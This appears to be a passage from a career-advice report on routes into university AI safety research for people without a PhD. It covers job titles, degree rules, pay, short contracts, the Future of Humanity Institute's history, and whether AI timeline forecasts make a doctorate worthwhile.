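The simplest option is for a professor to apply as PI and name the Specialist as a co-investigator. UC San Diego doesn't require an exception for co-investigators, who have less formal authority than co-PIs. The Specialist gets credit on the proposal and can do most of the research.

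UC San Diego prohibits listing someone as the head of a project if they will contribute only a nominal amount of time, so the Specialist has to find a professor who is interested in the question and has time to work on it. That may be easy in a large AI safety group, but the project might not happen on a campus with only one, overworked safety professor.

If the Specialist wants to be co-PI, the department has to request an exception from the vice chancellor for research at least ten business days before the funder's deadline. The request must explain why the person is qualified, how the project fits the department's goals, and who will pay their salary if the funder rejects the proposal. The university can approve the request if the person is highly qualified, the project is in the university's interest, and there is enough space and equipment. Approval for one grant doesn't guarantee approval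 for the next.

UC San Diego is more encouraging to Assistant Project Scientists. It typically approves their requests to lead a grant, because it wants them to become independent, and can approve two years of applications at once. It rarely lets postdocs lead ordinary grants, but routinely agrees if they will move to an assistant research or project scientist title before the grant starts. Almost everyone who benefits from these arrangements already has a doctorate. The university's guidance has no similar path for Specialists.

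In computing, a researcher who can't lead a grant also has less say over which PhD students to recruit and what they work on, because professors' grants often pay for those students. Specialists often train junior researchers, according to the University of California. But they have no formal teaching duties, and a PhD student they guide every day still needs a professor as official supervisor.

At San Diego, Specialists may work without direct supervision but usually not independently, which also limits their choice of research. If their professor's next grant is for medical AI, a Specialist who wants to keep working on deceptive agents may have to change topic or leave. A supportive professor can give a Specialist a lot of freedom, but it may end when the professor moves to another university.

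Someone who prefers technical work to managing people and budgets may be happier as a Specialist than as a professor. But the job may be a poor route to starting a research group, because even after several good years, a Specialist may have no grants or students of their own.

### Can a Specialist move up to a research-scientist title?

A person without a doctorate can become a Project Scientist or Professional Researcher at the University of California if the campus chancellor waives the degree requirement. UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual* also lets the dean of a division waive it for Project Scientists, so a department there may have fewer people to persuade. The university doesn't publish how many exceptions it makes, but they are probably rare.

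Applying to an advertised job is unlikely to work, because both Berkeley jobs above Specialist list a doctorate as a basic qualification.

A more realistic route is to become a Specialist first. Under the University of California contract, the university may skip the usual search when a Specialist moves to a Project Scientist or Professional Researcher job in the same laboratory or unit. A Specialist with several strong papers and the director's support could ask for the new title and an exception to the degree requirement together. Both are at the university's discretion, so a director's vague promise to arrange this later is a poor reason to accept a low Specialist salary.

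The University of California says that the ability to secure independent funding doesn't by itself qualify someone as a Professional Researcher. Even if an AI safety foundation offered to pay the whole salary of a researcher without a PhD, the campus would still have to decide that their research was equivalent to a professor's and that they deserved an exception.

The UC Davis chart suggests that a Specialist who regularly contributes enough to be an author may belong in one of the other two series. A Specialist with a doctorate can use this to argue for a better title and higher pay, but one without a doctorate may do the same work and remain a Specialist because the better title requires a PhD.

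### Research scientists at other universities

Georgia Tech's *Minimum Requirements for Research Faculty Ranks* (2024) requires only a bachelor's degree for Research Scientist I, the lowest rank. A Research Scientist II without a doctorate needs a master's and either three years of relevant full-time work since the master's or five since the bachelor's. A Senior Research Scientist without a doctorate needs a master's, either seven years of work since the master's or nine since the bachelor's, and a reputation among peers for mastering a complex and difficult field.

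The second way of counting helps people who studied while working. A software engineer who worked for five years after college and finished a part-time master's last month could already meet the minimum for Research Scientist II.

But the master's matters more at Georgia Tech than at the University of California. Someone with only a bachelor's degree can become a full Specialist at the University of California after enough years, but can't get past the lowest rank at Georgia Tech under these minimums. An experienced engineer without a master's might therefore prefer the University of California's rules, even though "Senior Research Scientist" sounds more impressive than "Specialist".

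A doctorate still speeds up promotion. Georgia Tech's College of Sciences has required researchers without a PhD to spend four years as a Research Scientist II before becoming a Senior Research Scientist. Those with a PhD needed only two years in that role, but at least four years of employment in total. AI researchers are more likely to work in computing or engineering, where the rules may be different.

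Some of these jobs have quite senior duties. Job Today's *Research Scientist*, a repost of an open-rank Georgia Tech advertisement, has the working title "Research Assistant Professor in Artificial Intelligence". The lowest rank requires a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering, physics or a related area. The duties include mentoring PhD students, postdocs and engineers who work on large AI models, and managing research that involves several principal investigators and institutions. An applicant with only a bachelor's might meet the formal requirement, but would need exceptional experience to show that they could do this work.

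Other jobs with the same title involve much more administration. AI-ALOE, an institute based at Georgia Tech that studies AI in adult education, has advertised for a Research Scientist II or Senior Research Scientist to organize meetings, retreats and workshops and help with research ethics approvals. Applicants with a master's and three years of experience could meet the minimum requirements. The title alone is a poor guide to how much research a job involves, so applicants who want to do research would benefit from asking how much of each week they would spend on it.

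At Carnegie Mellon University, the systems scientist track looks like a better match for an engineer than the research faculty track. *Associate Research Professor*, an advertisement from the university's Robotics Institute, says that research faculty do the work that most closely resembles a professor's. AcademicJobs' *Carnegie Mellon University Jobs* says that systems scientists must be of "sufficiently high caliber and specific talent" to justify faculty status. Someone with an exceptional engineering record could fit that description, but a particular advertisement could still require a PhD. Systems scientists can also be co-PIs, so the title is more useful than Specialist for someone who wants to help lead a project.

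Columbia University's requirement is closer to the one for California's two higher titles. Its *Research Appointments* says that officers of research hold a doctorate or "professional equivalent". That phrase might cover an outstanding industrial researcher, or only someone with a professional degree such as a medical doctorate. An applicant should ask the department which it means, and whether it has ever appointed someone to the title they want on the basis of experience.

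## What do staff-engineer and center-funded jobs offer people trained outside academia?

People without a PhD have a better chance of getting a staff-engineer or center-funded job than any other university research job. Many of these jobs require a bachelor's or master's degree plus experience, and a few list only skills. But the contracts are usually short, and someone else often chooses the research. A center's director can sometimes drop the PhD requirement, but the university controls the job titles, much of the pay and whether the contract continues.

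### What staff engineers do

Some of the most specialized engineering jobs are in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. Researchers need to see and change a model's internal activity, which AI companies' commercial services generally don't allow. They can do this with open models, but the largest ones need more computing power than most university groups have. Northeastern University is building a service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, that runs these models and lets researchers across the United States experiment on them remotely.

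In 2024 the project advertised for an engineer to help build it. According to the job ad, Northeastern University's *Principal Research Software Engineer*, the engineer schedules jobs on the service's processors, manages accounts and quotas, fixes security and stability problems, and tests new code before release. Much of this resembles work at a cloud computing company, but the engineer also has to know interpretability methods and talk to researchers about what they need. Even a fast service would be useless to them if it hid the part of the model they wanted to study.

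MIT's *Technical Associate I* job is more junior and closer to research. It supports a group that studies the inner workings of language models. Applicants need experience in interpretability and in the mathematical modeling of complex systems, and must be able to write concise research reports. The job also includes providing training and administrative help, so applicants should ask how much of the week is left for experiments.

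MIT FutureTech is a group of economists, computer scientists and engineers who study progress in computing and AI. *Opportunities at FutureTech* includes jobs for a software developer, who maintains the group's websites and databases, and a technical associate in robotics, who designs and runs machine learning experiments. The robotics associate also leads at least one project from start to finish and contributes to the resulting papers. Someone who hopes to move into research would learn much more from the robotics job, though the developer job might suit a strong programmer better.

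Authorship matters because later employers, including universities, find papers the easiest evidence to judge. Northeastern's advertisement doesn't mention papers, but Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, an engineer on the project, is the first author of its main paper, which appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Practice varies between groups, so applicants can check whether a lab's past engineers appear on its papers, and in what position.

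### Degrees and pay

Northeastern required a master's degree and at least six years' experience, while the MIT interpretability job requires a bachelor's degree in computer science and two years of research experience. MIT counts undergraduate research, so a recent graduate could qualify. Its degree requirement excludes self-taught engineers without a degree, even skilled ones.

The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), the university's applied research arm, states how much work experience can replace an advanced degree. For one technical grade whose holders work with little direction, GTRI (2024) asks for five to eight years' experience with a bachelor's degree, three to six with a master's, or up to three with a PhD. At the low end of each range, a PhD replaces five years of work. Many American PhDs take about that long, so for this grade an engineer who went straight to work after college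 loses little or nothing by skipping the doctorate.

Engineers may earn as much as scientists with doctorates, or more. An online tally of 2025 filings for H-1B work visas, *Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, lists average salaries of about $110,700 for MIT's research engineers, $90,900 for its research scientists and $72,400 for its postdocs. The size of the gap is uncertain, because only eight of the records are for research engineers, and the data covers every subject and leaves out everyone who didn't need the visa. But it makes sense that a university would have to pay engineers more, because they can easily leave for a software company.

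A junior job may pay far less. MIT has no formal pay structure for technical staff on research grants, a group that probably includes technical associates. Its *Information for Applicants* gives only a minimum, $50,000 as of January 2024. Applicants therefore have room to negotiate, at least if the grant is large enough.

### How a grant becomes a job

When a foundation supports a center, the university holds the money and takes a share, called overhead or indirect costs, for buildings, accounting, legal work and other services. The director decides how to spend the rest, within the terms of the grant.

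Suppose a foundation gives a center $600,000 for two years, and the university charges overhead of 20% on what the center spends. The center can spend $500,000, and the university gets $100,000. An engineer paid $110,000 a year, with benefits worth another 25%, costs $275,000 over the two years. A postdoc paid $71,000 a year, with the same benefits, costs $177,500. That leaves $47,500 for computing, which might not last long if the group trains its own models.

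At an overhead rate of 60%, the center could spend only $375,000. It could still employ the engineer for two years, but the postdoc for only about one. Rates above 50% are common on federal grants to American research universities, while many foundations pay much less, so a center with foundation money can often create more jobs per dollar than one with a government grant.

After the director writes the engineer's job description, the personnel office chooses a title and pay grade, and the center advertises the job. Under MIT's *2.1 Hiring and Placement*, term employees have a fixed end date, typically because of limited funding or a project deadline, and generally stay for less than two years.

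### What a director can change

Requirements can vary a lot within one group, as they do at MIT FutureTech. Its AI Risk Initiative, which catalogs risks from AI and ways to reduce them, has sought a senior researcher to lead evidence reviews and surveys, manage junior researchers and help write grant proposals. MIT FutureTech's *Senior Researcher* lists a PhD as preferred, not required. Applicants need at least five years' experience in applied research methods, as well as publications or other research output. They complete a short test task, an interview and possibly a paid work trial, which give people without a conventional academic record a chance to demonstrate their skills.

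In June 2026 the same group advertised for a research scientist to study how fast AI is progressing and what this means for the economy. MIT FutureTech's *Research Scientist 1* (2026) requires a PhD and two years' experience. The group may have wanted someone with more academic training because the research scientist has to develop new methods and publish original research. But the senior researcher also leads research and supervises people, which suggests that the job title explains part of the difference.

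FutureTech has required even less for temporary work. In January 2026 it sought a part-time contractor for a six-month job building software that uses language models to find and classify documents about AI risk. The posting, MIT FutureTech's *ML Engineer* (2026), lists software engineering, Python and clear communication with researchers as required skills, but not a degree. Research assistants there need at least a bachelor's degree, according to MIT FutureTech's *Research Assistant*.

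Directors can also write a job description so specific that hardly anyone qualifies. MIT's *Research Scientist 3* job is to lead research on AI systems that prove their own outputs correct. Applicants must already have done foundational work on "Self-Proving Models", the framework behind the project. The description reads as though the lab had a particular person in mind. That job requires a PhD, but a director could write an equally narrow description around the work of someone without one, if the rules for the job title allowed it.

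| Job | Degree | Experience | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern, principal research software engineer | Master's | Six years | No end date given |
| MIT, interpretability technical associate | Bachelor's in computer science | Two years of research | Funded through September 2027 |
| MIT FutureTech, research assistant | Bachelor's, master's preferred | Strong data analysis background | One year, renewable |
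| MIT FutureTech, machine learning engineer | None listed | Building software with language models | Six months, part-time |
| MIT FutureTech, senior researcher | PhD preferred | Five years in applied research | One year, renewable |
| MIT FutureTech, research scientist 1 | PhD | Two years | No end date given |
| MIT, research scientist 3 | PhD | Foundational work on the same framework | Two years, renewable |

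Some hiring rules are beyond the director's control. Harvard's *Chapter 13G.1* requires research scientists to have a doctorate, so a director who wants to hire someone without one has to use a different job title. Virginia Tech's (2016) rules for research faculty were more flexible, letting people with a lesser degree and substantial experience take posts that normally required a doctorate. But the department head, the dean and the university's central research office all had to approve each exception, and an experienced engineer with another job offer might not wait for all three.

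A university's HR office can also set the pay. MIT FutureTech once advertised a postdoc in AI performance and safety at $65,000 to $75,000 and added that "MIT HR set these salaries, unfortunately". MIT's minimum postdoc salary has since risen to $71,000, according to its *Postdoctoral Salary and Health Insurance Rates*. So more money from a foundation won't necessarily let a director match a company's offer.

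Immigration rules can mean that applicants from abroad still need a PhD. For its senior researcher job, FutureTech offers a J-1 visa, which is for exchange visitors, only to people with a PhD. A British researcher with a master's degree and ten years' experience could meet every requirement in the advertisement and still be unable to take the job, unless they already had permission to work in the United States.

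### Short contracts and little promotion

Someone who starts a one-year contract in January and wants to avoid a gap in pay may have to begin looking for another job by the summer, just as the first experiments produce results. A late start can also leave less than a year of funding. MIT's interpretability job is funded through September 2027, so a person who started in January 2027 would be sure of only nine months.

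Renewal depends on the engineer's performance and on new funding, which the engineer can't control. Jobs are safer at a center with several funders. MIT FutureTech has received money from the National Science Foundation, Microsoft, IBM and others. It also told applicants for its head of operations job that it was one of the ten largest recipients of grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy in global catastrophic risk and AI governance. If a funder that large changed its priorities, the group might not be able to replace the money before people's contracts ended.

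Staff engineers can sometimes reach senior positions. MIT's highest research staff titles include senior research engineer, and MIT's *5.3 Academic Research Staff Appointments* doesn't mention a degree for it. Candidates must show research ability equal to a tenured professor's, but they can do this through excellent leadership of technical projects as well as conventional scholarship. The appointment has no end date and comes with principal investigator status and a year's notice of termination, even if the lab closes.

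Few people become senior research engineers. MIT limits the number of senior research engineers, scientists and associates in a department to 20% of the number of tenured faculty, so a department with 40 tenured professors could have at most eight in total. A separate limit covers the whole university. Senior research engineers have more freedom than almost any other non-professors, but they generally have to raise money for their own salaries, so they would spend much of their time writing grant proposals.

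An engineer at a small center may not be able to get promoted, because the next job up might be director, a job usually held by a professor, or might require a doctorate. The engineer's best chance of a raise is then to move to a company, another university or a nonprofit.

### The Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2024

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford is a useful test of how freely a rich, well-known center can hire. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, and AI safety became one of its main subjects after 2010. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), by one of its longest-serving researchers, is the fullest account of it.

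FHI set out to give credentials little weight, but it couldn't always do so. In its first years it had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom. Professors from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels and wanted people whose work other academics would understand, so the institute had to choose some of its researchers to satisfy them. Someone who had mostly written online about superintelligent machines would find it hard to meet that standard.

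The Future of Humanity Institute hired several people without doctorates. In 2011 and 2012 it took on its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey. Armstrong had a doctorate in mathematics, but Dewey came from Google and doesn't appear to have had one. Miles Brundage joined as an AI policy research fellow just after defending his dissertation proposal at Arizona State University, and he was still working on his PhD when ASU News' *ASU student explores new frontiers of artificial intelligence, responsible innovation through collaboration* (2017) profiled him.

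David Dalrymple is the clearest case. His CV lists a master's degree from MIT, earned at 16, and two unfinished PhDs. He says he was a research fellow at FHI from 2021 to 2023 and developed a proposal there for making AI systems safe through formal engineering methods. Max Daniel, who has a master's degree in mathematics, also worked at FHI, but his biography doesn't specify whether he did research or managed projects there.

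Money was not FHI's main obstacle in its later years. At its peak the institute had about 40 staff. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second gift was then the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, which housed FHI, and FHI never spent a large part of it. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and the hiring freezes that followed. By his count, it took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

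Sandberg's account is somewhat inconsistent about credentials. He complains that the rules made it impossible to hire anyone but conventional academics, by which he means postdocs from elite universities, and that this sometimes kept FHI from hiring people from underrepresented groups. Yet Dalrymple had nothing like that background. The rules may have differed by post or changed over time, or Sandberg may have exaggerated. He is more specific about senior researchers from other disciplines, saying that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint them because it was part of the philosophy faculty.

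FHI was unsure how unusual hires would work out, so it gave them contracts of two or three years. It was almost impossible to fire anyone at Oxford, but the institute could let a short contract expire if the hire didn't work out. Sandberg estimates that FHI offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired. The short contracts probably helped unconventional applicants get in, but they also meant that most of them had to find another job within three years.

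In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from raising money and hiring. Dalrymple's appointment the following year suggests that there were exceptions or that his post was agreed before the freeze. FHI still shrank, because it couldn't replace junior researchers who left when their contracts ended. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, became an independent nonprofit in 2021. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024, according to its closing statement, which cites "increasing administrative headwinds" (Future of Humanity Institute, 2024).

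Most of this story comes from people who worked at FHI, and the faculty might tell it differently. Sandberg admits that the institute neglected university politics, misjudged how other departments would read its messages, and didn't organize itself well as it grew. A center with better relations might have kept its hiring rights. But even a friendly faculty can get a new head or a new policy, and researchers on two-year contracts would then have little protection.

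The people without doctorates did well afterward, mostly outside universities. Dalrymple now directs a £59 million AI safety research program at ARIA, a British government funding agency. Dewey became Open Philanthropy's program officer for risks from advanced AI and later received a $175,000 grant for his own alignment work (Open Philanthropy, 2022). Daniel joined the same foundation in November 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Max Daniel*. Brundage went to OpenAI. Allan Dafoe, a former Yale professor who founded the governance team, moved to Google DeepMind, where Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* lists him as director of frontier safety and governance.

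None of the four without a finished doctorate used FHI to get a tenure-track job, though they may not have wanted one. Their careers suggest that a few years at a well-known center can impress funders, governments and AI companies, even if it doesn't help someone become a professor.

### Can philanthropic money open faculty posts?

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025) is one of the largest funders of AI safety research. In early 2025 it invited technical proposals and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered grants of roughly $50,000 to $5 million, including "academic start-up packages" for new professors and people looking for faculty jobs.

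Departments usually pay the start-up costs of a new professor's lab. If a foundation offers a candidate $500,000, the department can spend less of its own money on them, which might decide a close vote between two finalists. The money could also persuade someone with a university offer to choose academia over a company.

The call didn't require applicants to have a university offer, and it didn't explicitly require a PhD. But an applicant without a doctorate would usually fail the basic qualifications check before anyone considered the funding they might bring. So these packages mainly help people who are already competitive for faculty jobs, and they may draw more of them into AI safety.

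Philanthropy can do more to open jobs to people without PhDs when it funds the post itself. York's 2025 lectureship in AI safety, initially supported by a foundation's gift, was open to people with "equivalent experience". Cambridge's assistant professorship in global risk also started with time-limited funding but required a PhD. A foundation that wants to avoid that requirement would have to negotiate with the university before giving the money. It might fail, especially where the PhD is a university-wide rule, as at British Columbia.

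Other parts of the call were more useful to people outside the faculty job market. A grant for a single project could cover salaries for the applicant and their collaborators for six months to two years. A professor could use one to hire an engineer without a PhD, and an engineer with a good idea could help write the proposal and ask to be included in the budget. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy also funded new research organizations, though it set a higher bar for them. It had a separate program for individuals who wanted to move into the field.

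Someone with a personal fellowship might also be able to join a university as a visitor or fellow. MIT reserves the title of postdoctoral fellow for people with doctorates, but it has a parallel title, research fellow, for people with "comparable professional qualifications". Research fellows usually work under a professor's supervision. They aren't MIT employees, don't get staff benefits and can't be principal investigators, so the position suits someone who mainly wants colleagues and lab access for a year or two.

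### What independent institutes offer instead

Independent nonprofits compete with universities for many of the same people and can set their own degree requirements. FAR.AI, a research institute in Berkeley with more than 30 staff, looks for research scientists with a PhD or several years' research experience, and welcomes unconventional backgrounds. It pays $120,000 to $190,000. Applicants take a programming test, have a few interviews and then normally do a paid trial of one or two weeks.

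The trial matters a great deal to applicants without a doctorate because FAR.AI can watch them do research, while a university committee has to guess from papers and letters whether they can. If FAR.AI misjudges an applicant, it loses two weeks' pay instead of being committed to a two-year contract. However, people with full-time jobs may find it difficult to take two weeks off.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, is more demanding about publications. In its *Research Engineer/Scientist* job ad, it seeks current PhD students or researchers with several papers at leading machine learning conferences, or important research at a leading AI lab. It may consider exceptional candidates with strong publication records "regardless of degree level". Workshop papers and many journal papers count for less. An engineer with no publications would probably have a better chance at MIT's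 interpretability job, even though MIT requires a bachelor's degree and the center doesn't.

The center pays $140,000 to $200,000. That is at least $65,000 more than the top of FutureTech's old postdoc range, and even the minimum is above the average for MIT research engineers in the 2025 visa filings. Berkeley offered a similar salary for its AI safety research scientist but required a PhD. For people without doctorates, the pay gap between universities and nonprofits is probably wider than a comparison of research scientists' salaries suggests.

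The nonprofits also differ in how much freedom they give researchers. FAR.AI expects its research scientists to explore new directions as well as lead existing ones. At the Center for AI Safety, the research director selects the projects, and researchers have substantial freedom in how to pursue them. The second arrangement resembles a staff engineer's job at a university, where a professor usually chooses the projects.

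Universities can offer things that neither institute easily matches, such as courses, seminars in many fields, and daily contact with professors who might later write a reference or supervise a doctorate. These are most valuable to someone early in their career who doesn't yet know what they want to work on. An experienced engineer who already has a research idea and several papers may get more from a nonprofit, unless the university job gives them access to a collaborator or model they can't get elsewhere.

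## Is a PhD worth its years for someone who wants to do AI safety research at a university?

A PhD is worth the time mainly for people who want to become professors, because they can rarely qualify without one. Someone who would be happy as a staff engineer or a center researcher can often learn many of the same skills in a good job. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right, a student who starts a PhD in 2027 will finish years after AI can do the research itself.

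### What a doctorate teaches and what it certifies

PhD students learn to choose research questions, abandon the bad ones and finish projects that take years. Universities also require the degree for most professorships, which come with the right to supervise doctoral students and lead grants.

A strong record outside academia can replace much of the training a PhD provides. An engineer who has taken three projects from a first idea to a conference paper has shown most of the skills needed for a dissertation. It is much harder to replace the degree as a qualification for faculty jobs, because most of the faculty advertisements described earlier required a finished or nearly finished doctorate.

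The 80,000 Hours careers guide distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from contributors, who carry out the research. It treats a PhD as practically the default for leads, the vast majority of whom have one. Contributors often have better ways to prepare, such as working as a software or machine learning engineer, and some later become leads. The boundary between the two roles is blurring at some large AI companies.

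### Gleave's case for a PhD

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024) argues that people entering the field undervalue the degree. The essay gives the views of Adam Gleave, who finished a PhD in AI at Berkeley in 2022 and founded the research institute FAR.AI. He doesn't think most people in AI safety need a doctorate, but he recommends one for those who want to develop their own research agenda and eventually supervise others.

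His main argument is that a mentor speeds up feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, and someone working alone may learn only at the end that it was a bad one. An experienced mentor can often tell immediately. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore gets about 26 judgments in those six months, along with the reasons behind them.

Gleave thinks the alternatives usually teach this less well. Independent researchers struggle to find mentors, and he estimates most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Research engineers learn to run experiments faster than PhD students do, but often on questions someone else chose. A PhD student with a hands-off adviser has three to five years of funding, enough to try two or more risky agendas.

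Gleave also concedes that a PhD does very little to teach students how to judge whether a result matters for safety, so they have to learn that at workshops, through internships or from other safety researchers. He acknowledges that many PhD students have mental health problems. He would rather see someone work as an engineer at a top safety nonprofit than do a PhD at a low-ranked program where nobody works on safety.

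### The replies to Gleave

In the harshest comment on Gleave's essay, a reader argued that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job would be better preparation than a PhD without an honest and capable adviser. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such labs but rejected the conclusion. He replied that even an ordinary PhD teaches people to compare a method with a simple baseline, repeat an experiment with different random seeds and report confidence intervals. He often finds these practices missing from safety research by people who had neither a PhD nor a close mentor.

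Another commenter, with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, guessed that developing and evaluating research programs takes up less than 1% of a student's time. Others pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without PhDs. One person with no undergraduate degree described publishing papers, joining OpenAI and getting regular advice from a manager there, but warned others not to generalize from such an unusual case. One commenter thought five years as a research engineer was probably somewhat better training than most PhDs.

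Nobody in this exchange had data comparing similar people who took different routes. Most research leads have doctorates, but this is weak evidence that doctorates produce research leads, because selective programs admit people who might have succeeded anyway. Gleave said admissions might explain much of the good record he had seen. The disagreement is partly about the quality of the job on offer, since few people would choose a weak adviser over an excellent manager, or a weak manager over an excellent adviser.

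*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who quit an AI safety doctorate in Germany, makes a broader case against the degree. It argues that academics often don't know which safety problems matter inside AI companies, and that they lack the computing power and model access to work on many of them. A student may see their supervisor once a week and wait months to learn whether a project worked. As examples of success without a PhD, the essay cites the people leading interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, who have no graduate degrees. But it grants that professors need a PhD and that the freedom to try out ideas during one can build good research judgment.

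A reader replied that a PhD is the easiest source of research funding for someone who doesn't already have one, and that students can attend fellowships and training programs along the way. This is a strong argument for anyone who can't get a safety job, but a weaker one for someone in industry, since Gleave warns that leaving for a PhD means a massive pay cut. Good programs are also hard to get into. 80,000 Hours suggests that a top-20 machine learning program will probably expect something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference.

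Gleave has since been blunter about universities' limits. He told the AI news site Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that academic computer science isn't set up to train frontier models, which takes more than 100,000 processors and a team of expensive engineers. But he doesn't seem to have abandoned his advice, since his home page lists the essay among his more notable ones. His institute doesn't require a PhD.

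### Krueger's case for a university job

A PhD is the way into a tenure-track post like the one David Krueger took at Cambridge. In *AI x-risk reduction*, Krueger (2021) explained why he chose that post after his doctorate instead of a job in industry. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) He estimated that a professor could produce about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in a company. He also thought a professor could criticize technology companies and campaign for regulation more freely. Krueger added that he disliked coding, had more ideas than he could pursue alone and didn't want a boss.

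One commenter expected the field to grow more through research that opens up new questions than through direct mentoring, since students can get mentoring from ordinary PhD programs. Another worried that, because most of the influential research on language models already came from companies, a professor in that area might have an impact only through students who left for those companies. Krueger suggested working with industry, seeking government money for computing and using small test problems.

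After about a year in the job, he put more emphasis on academic standards. He argued that academics may still consider ideas that seem strange to them if researchers support those ideas with careful definitions or experiments, and that this also makes it easier to tell whether the research is making progress. A reader agreed but thought computer science was too dismissive of speculative work.

Krueger is now a professor at the University of Montreal, but he is on leave for 2026 and isn't accepting new students. He runs Evitable, a nonprofit he founded to inform and organize the public about AI risks. On the podcast For Humanity, he said that research alone wouldn't be enough and that there were less than five years to change course. He hasn't renounced his earlier case for academia, but he no longer spends his time on the mentoring that was central to it. His professorship did let him take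 a year away with a job to return to.

### Would the degree come too late?

Suppose someone applies this winter and starts a PhD in autumn 2027. The table uses 80,000 Hours' estimate of four to six years for the degree and adds two years for a postdoc, the figure a commenter gave Krueger.

| Stage | With a four-year PhD | With a six-year PhD |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the PhD | 2031 | 2033 |
| Finishes a postdoc and becomes a professor | 2033 | 2035 |
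| Tenure review, five to seven years later | 2038–2040 | 2040–2042 |

Some people skip the postdoc. Others need an extra year or two as a research assistant before a good program will admit them.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026), the AI Futures Project expects a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather replace all its human researchers with AI than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. The project also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

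On that forecast, the student would start the first semester about when AI could replace the best people in the field, and would become a professor six to eight years later. Neither Gleave's argument nor Krueger's holds if the forecast is right. Gleave wrote that becoming a research lead takes about five years on any route, and that it looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five. Krueger agreed with a commenter that, for someone only starting a PhD, academia becomes a clear win on timelines of 10 to 15 years.

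Lifland and colleagues emphasize that their forecast is uncertain. Their biggest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, the evaluation nonprofit, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate a speedup of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given a chance below 4% of such a speedup by November. They published quickly and say the modeling may contain errors. One of their simpler methods gives mid-2028.

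Their views have also moved a lot within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their 2025 scenario. By July, a preliminary update had raised this to 75%. In between, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that companies would value more than all their human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

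Even if the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2032, five years later than forecast, the student will still be working on the doctorate or partway through a postdoc. Uncertainty about the date helps the case for a doctorate only if there is a substantial chance that human research will still matter well into the 2030s.

### What can a student do in the meantime?

80,000 Hours answers part of this objection well by pointing out that a student with the right topic can do safety research from the first year, and that beginners spend much of their first two years learning in any job. A student who learns that there is less time than they thought can also leave. A commenter on Gleave's essay mentioned Stephen Casper, who worked on AI safety throughout his PhD.

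A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a PhD takes five years, during which a student produces half as much useful research per year as they would in a job. After graduating, they produce *q* times as much per year as they would have in the job. If human research matters for *T* more years, the job yields *T* years' worth of research. The PhD route yields 2.5 + *q*(*T* − 5), or *T*/2 if *T* is less than five.

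Another commenter suggested that a threefold improvement was plausible. With *q* = 3 and 15 years left, the job yields 15 and the PhD route 32.5. With two years left, the job yields 2 and the PhD route 1. So the student could gain much more from the PhD than they could lose.

Now suppose those are the only two possible futures. The table shows how likely the two-year future has to be before the job is the better choice. In the last column, research in that future counts ten times as much, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem. (One of Krueger's critics guessed at a factor of about ten per decade.)

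| Improvement from the PhD (*q*) | Job is better above this chance of a two-year future | Same, with research in that future counted tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 64% |
| 2 | 88% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 71% | 20% |
| 1.25 | Any chance | Any chance |

The answer depends on *q*, which nobody has measured. *q* compares a PhD with five years in a job, where people also learn, so a value of 3 looks high for someone who would have an excellent mentor at an AI company. It's more believable for someone who would otherwise work alone.

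Researchers also disagree about the weighting in the last column. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, argues that longer timelines give people more time to build up resources and understanding. It still concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if the critical period is two to ten years away, with direct work best at the shorter end of that range. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* warns that AI will probably disrupt plans that produce results only after it has transformed society. That warning applies more to a professorship in 2035 than to a paper written in the second year of a PhD.

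The calculation includes research but doesn't include job titles. In most departments, someone who wants to be a professor can't become one through the job, whatever the value of *q*. They have to decide how much they would regret spending the next five years on a degree whose main reward might no longer exist.

Lawsen (2023) argues in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, the post behind 80,000 Hours' advice, that personal fit matters more than timelines. He also calls it a mistake to do a PhD before checking whether you can go straight into the work you want. That seems right, and applying for jobs and doctoral programs in the same winter takes little extra effort. Anyone who chooses the PhD would do better with an adviser who lets them work on safety immediately and a topic that won't be obsolete by graduation. *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* recommends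 research questions about data, evaluation and safety for this reason.

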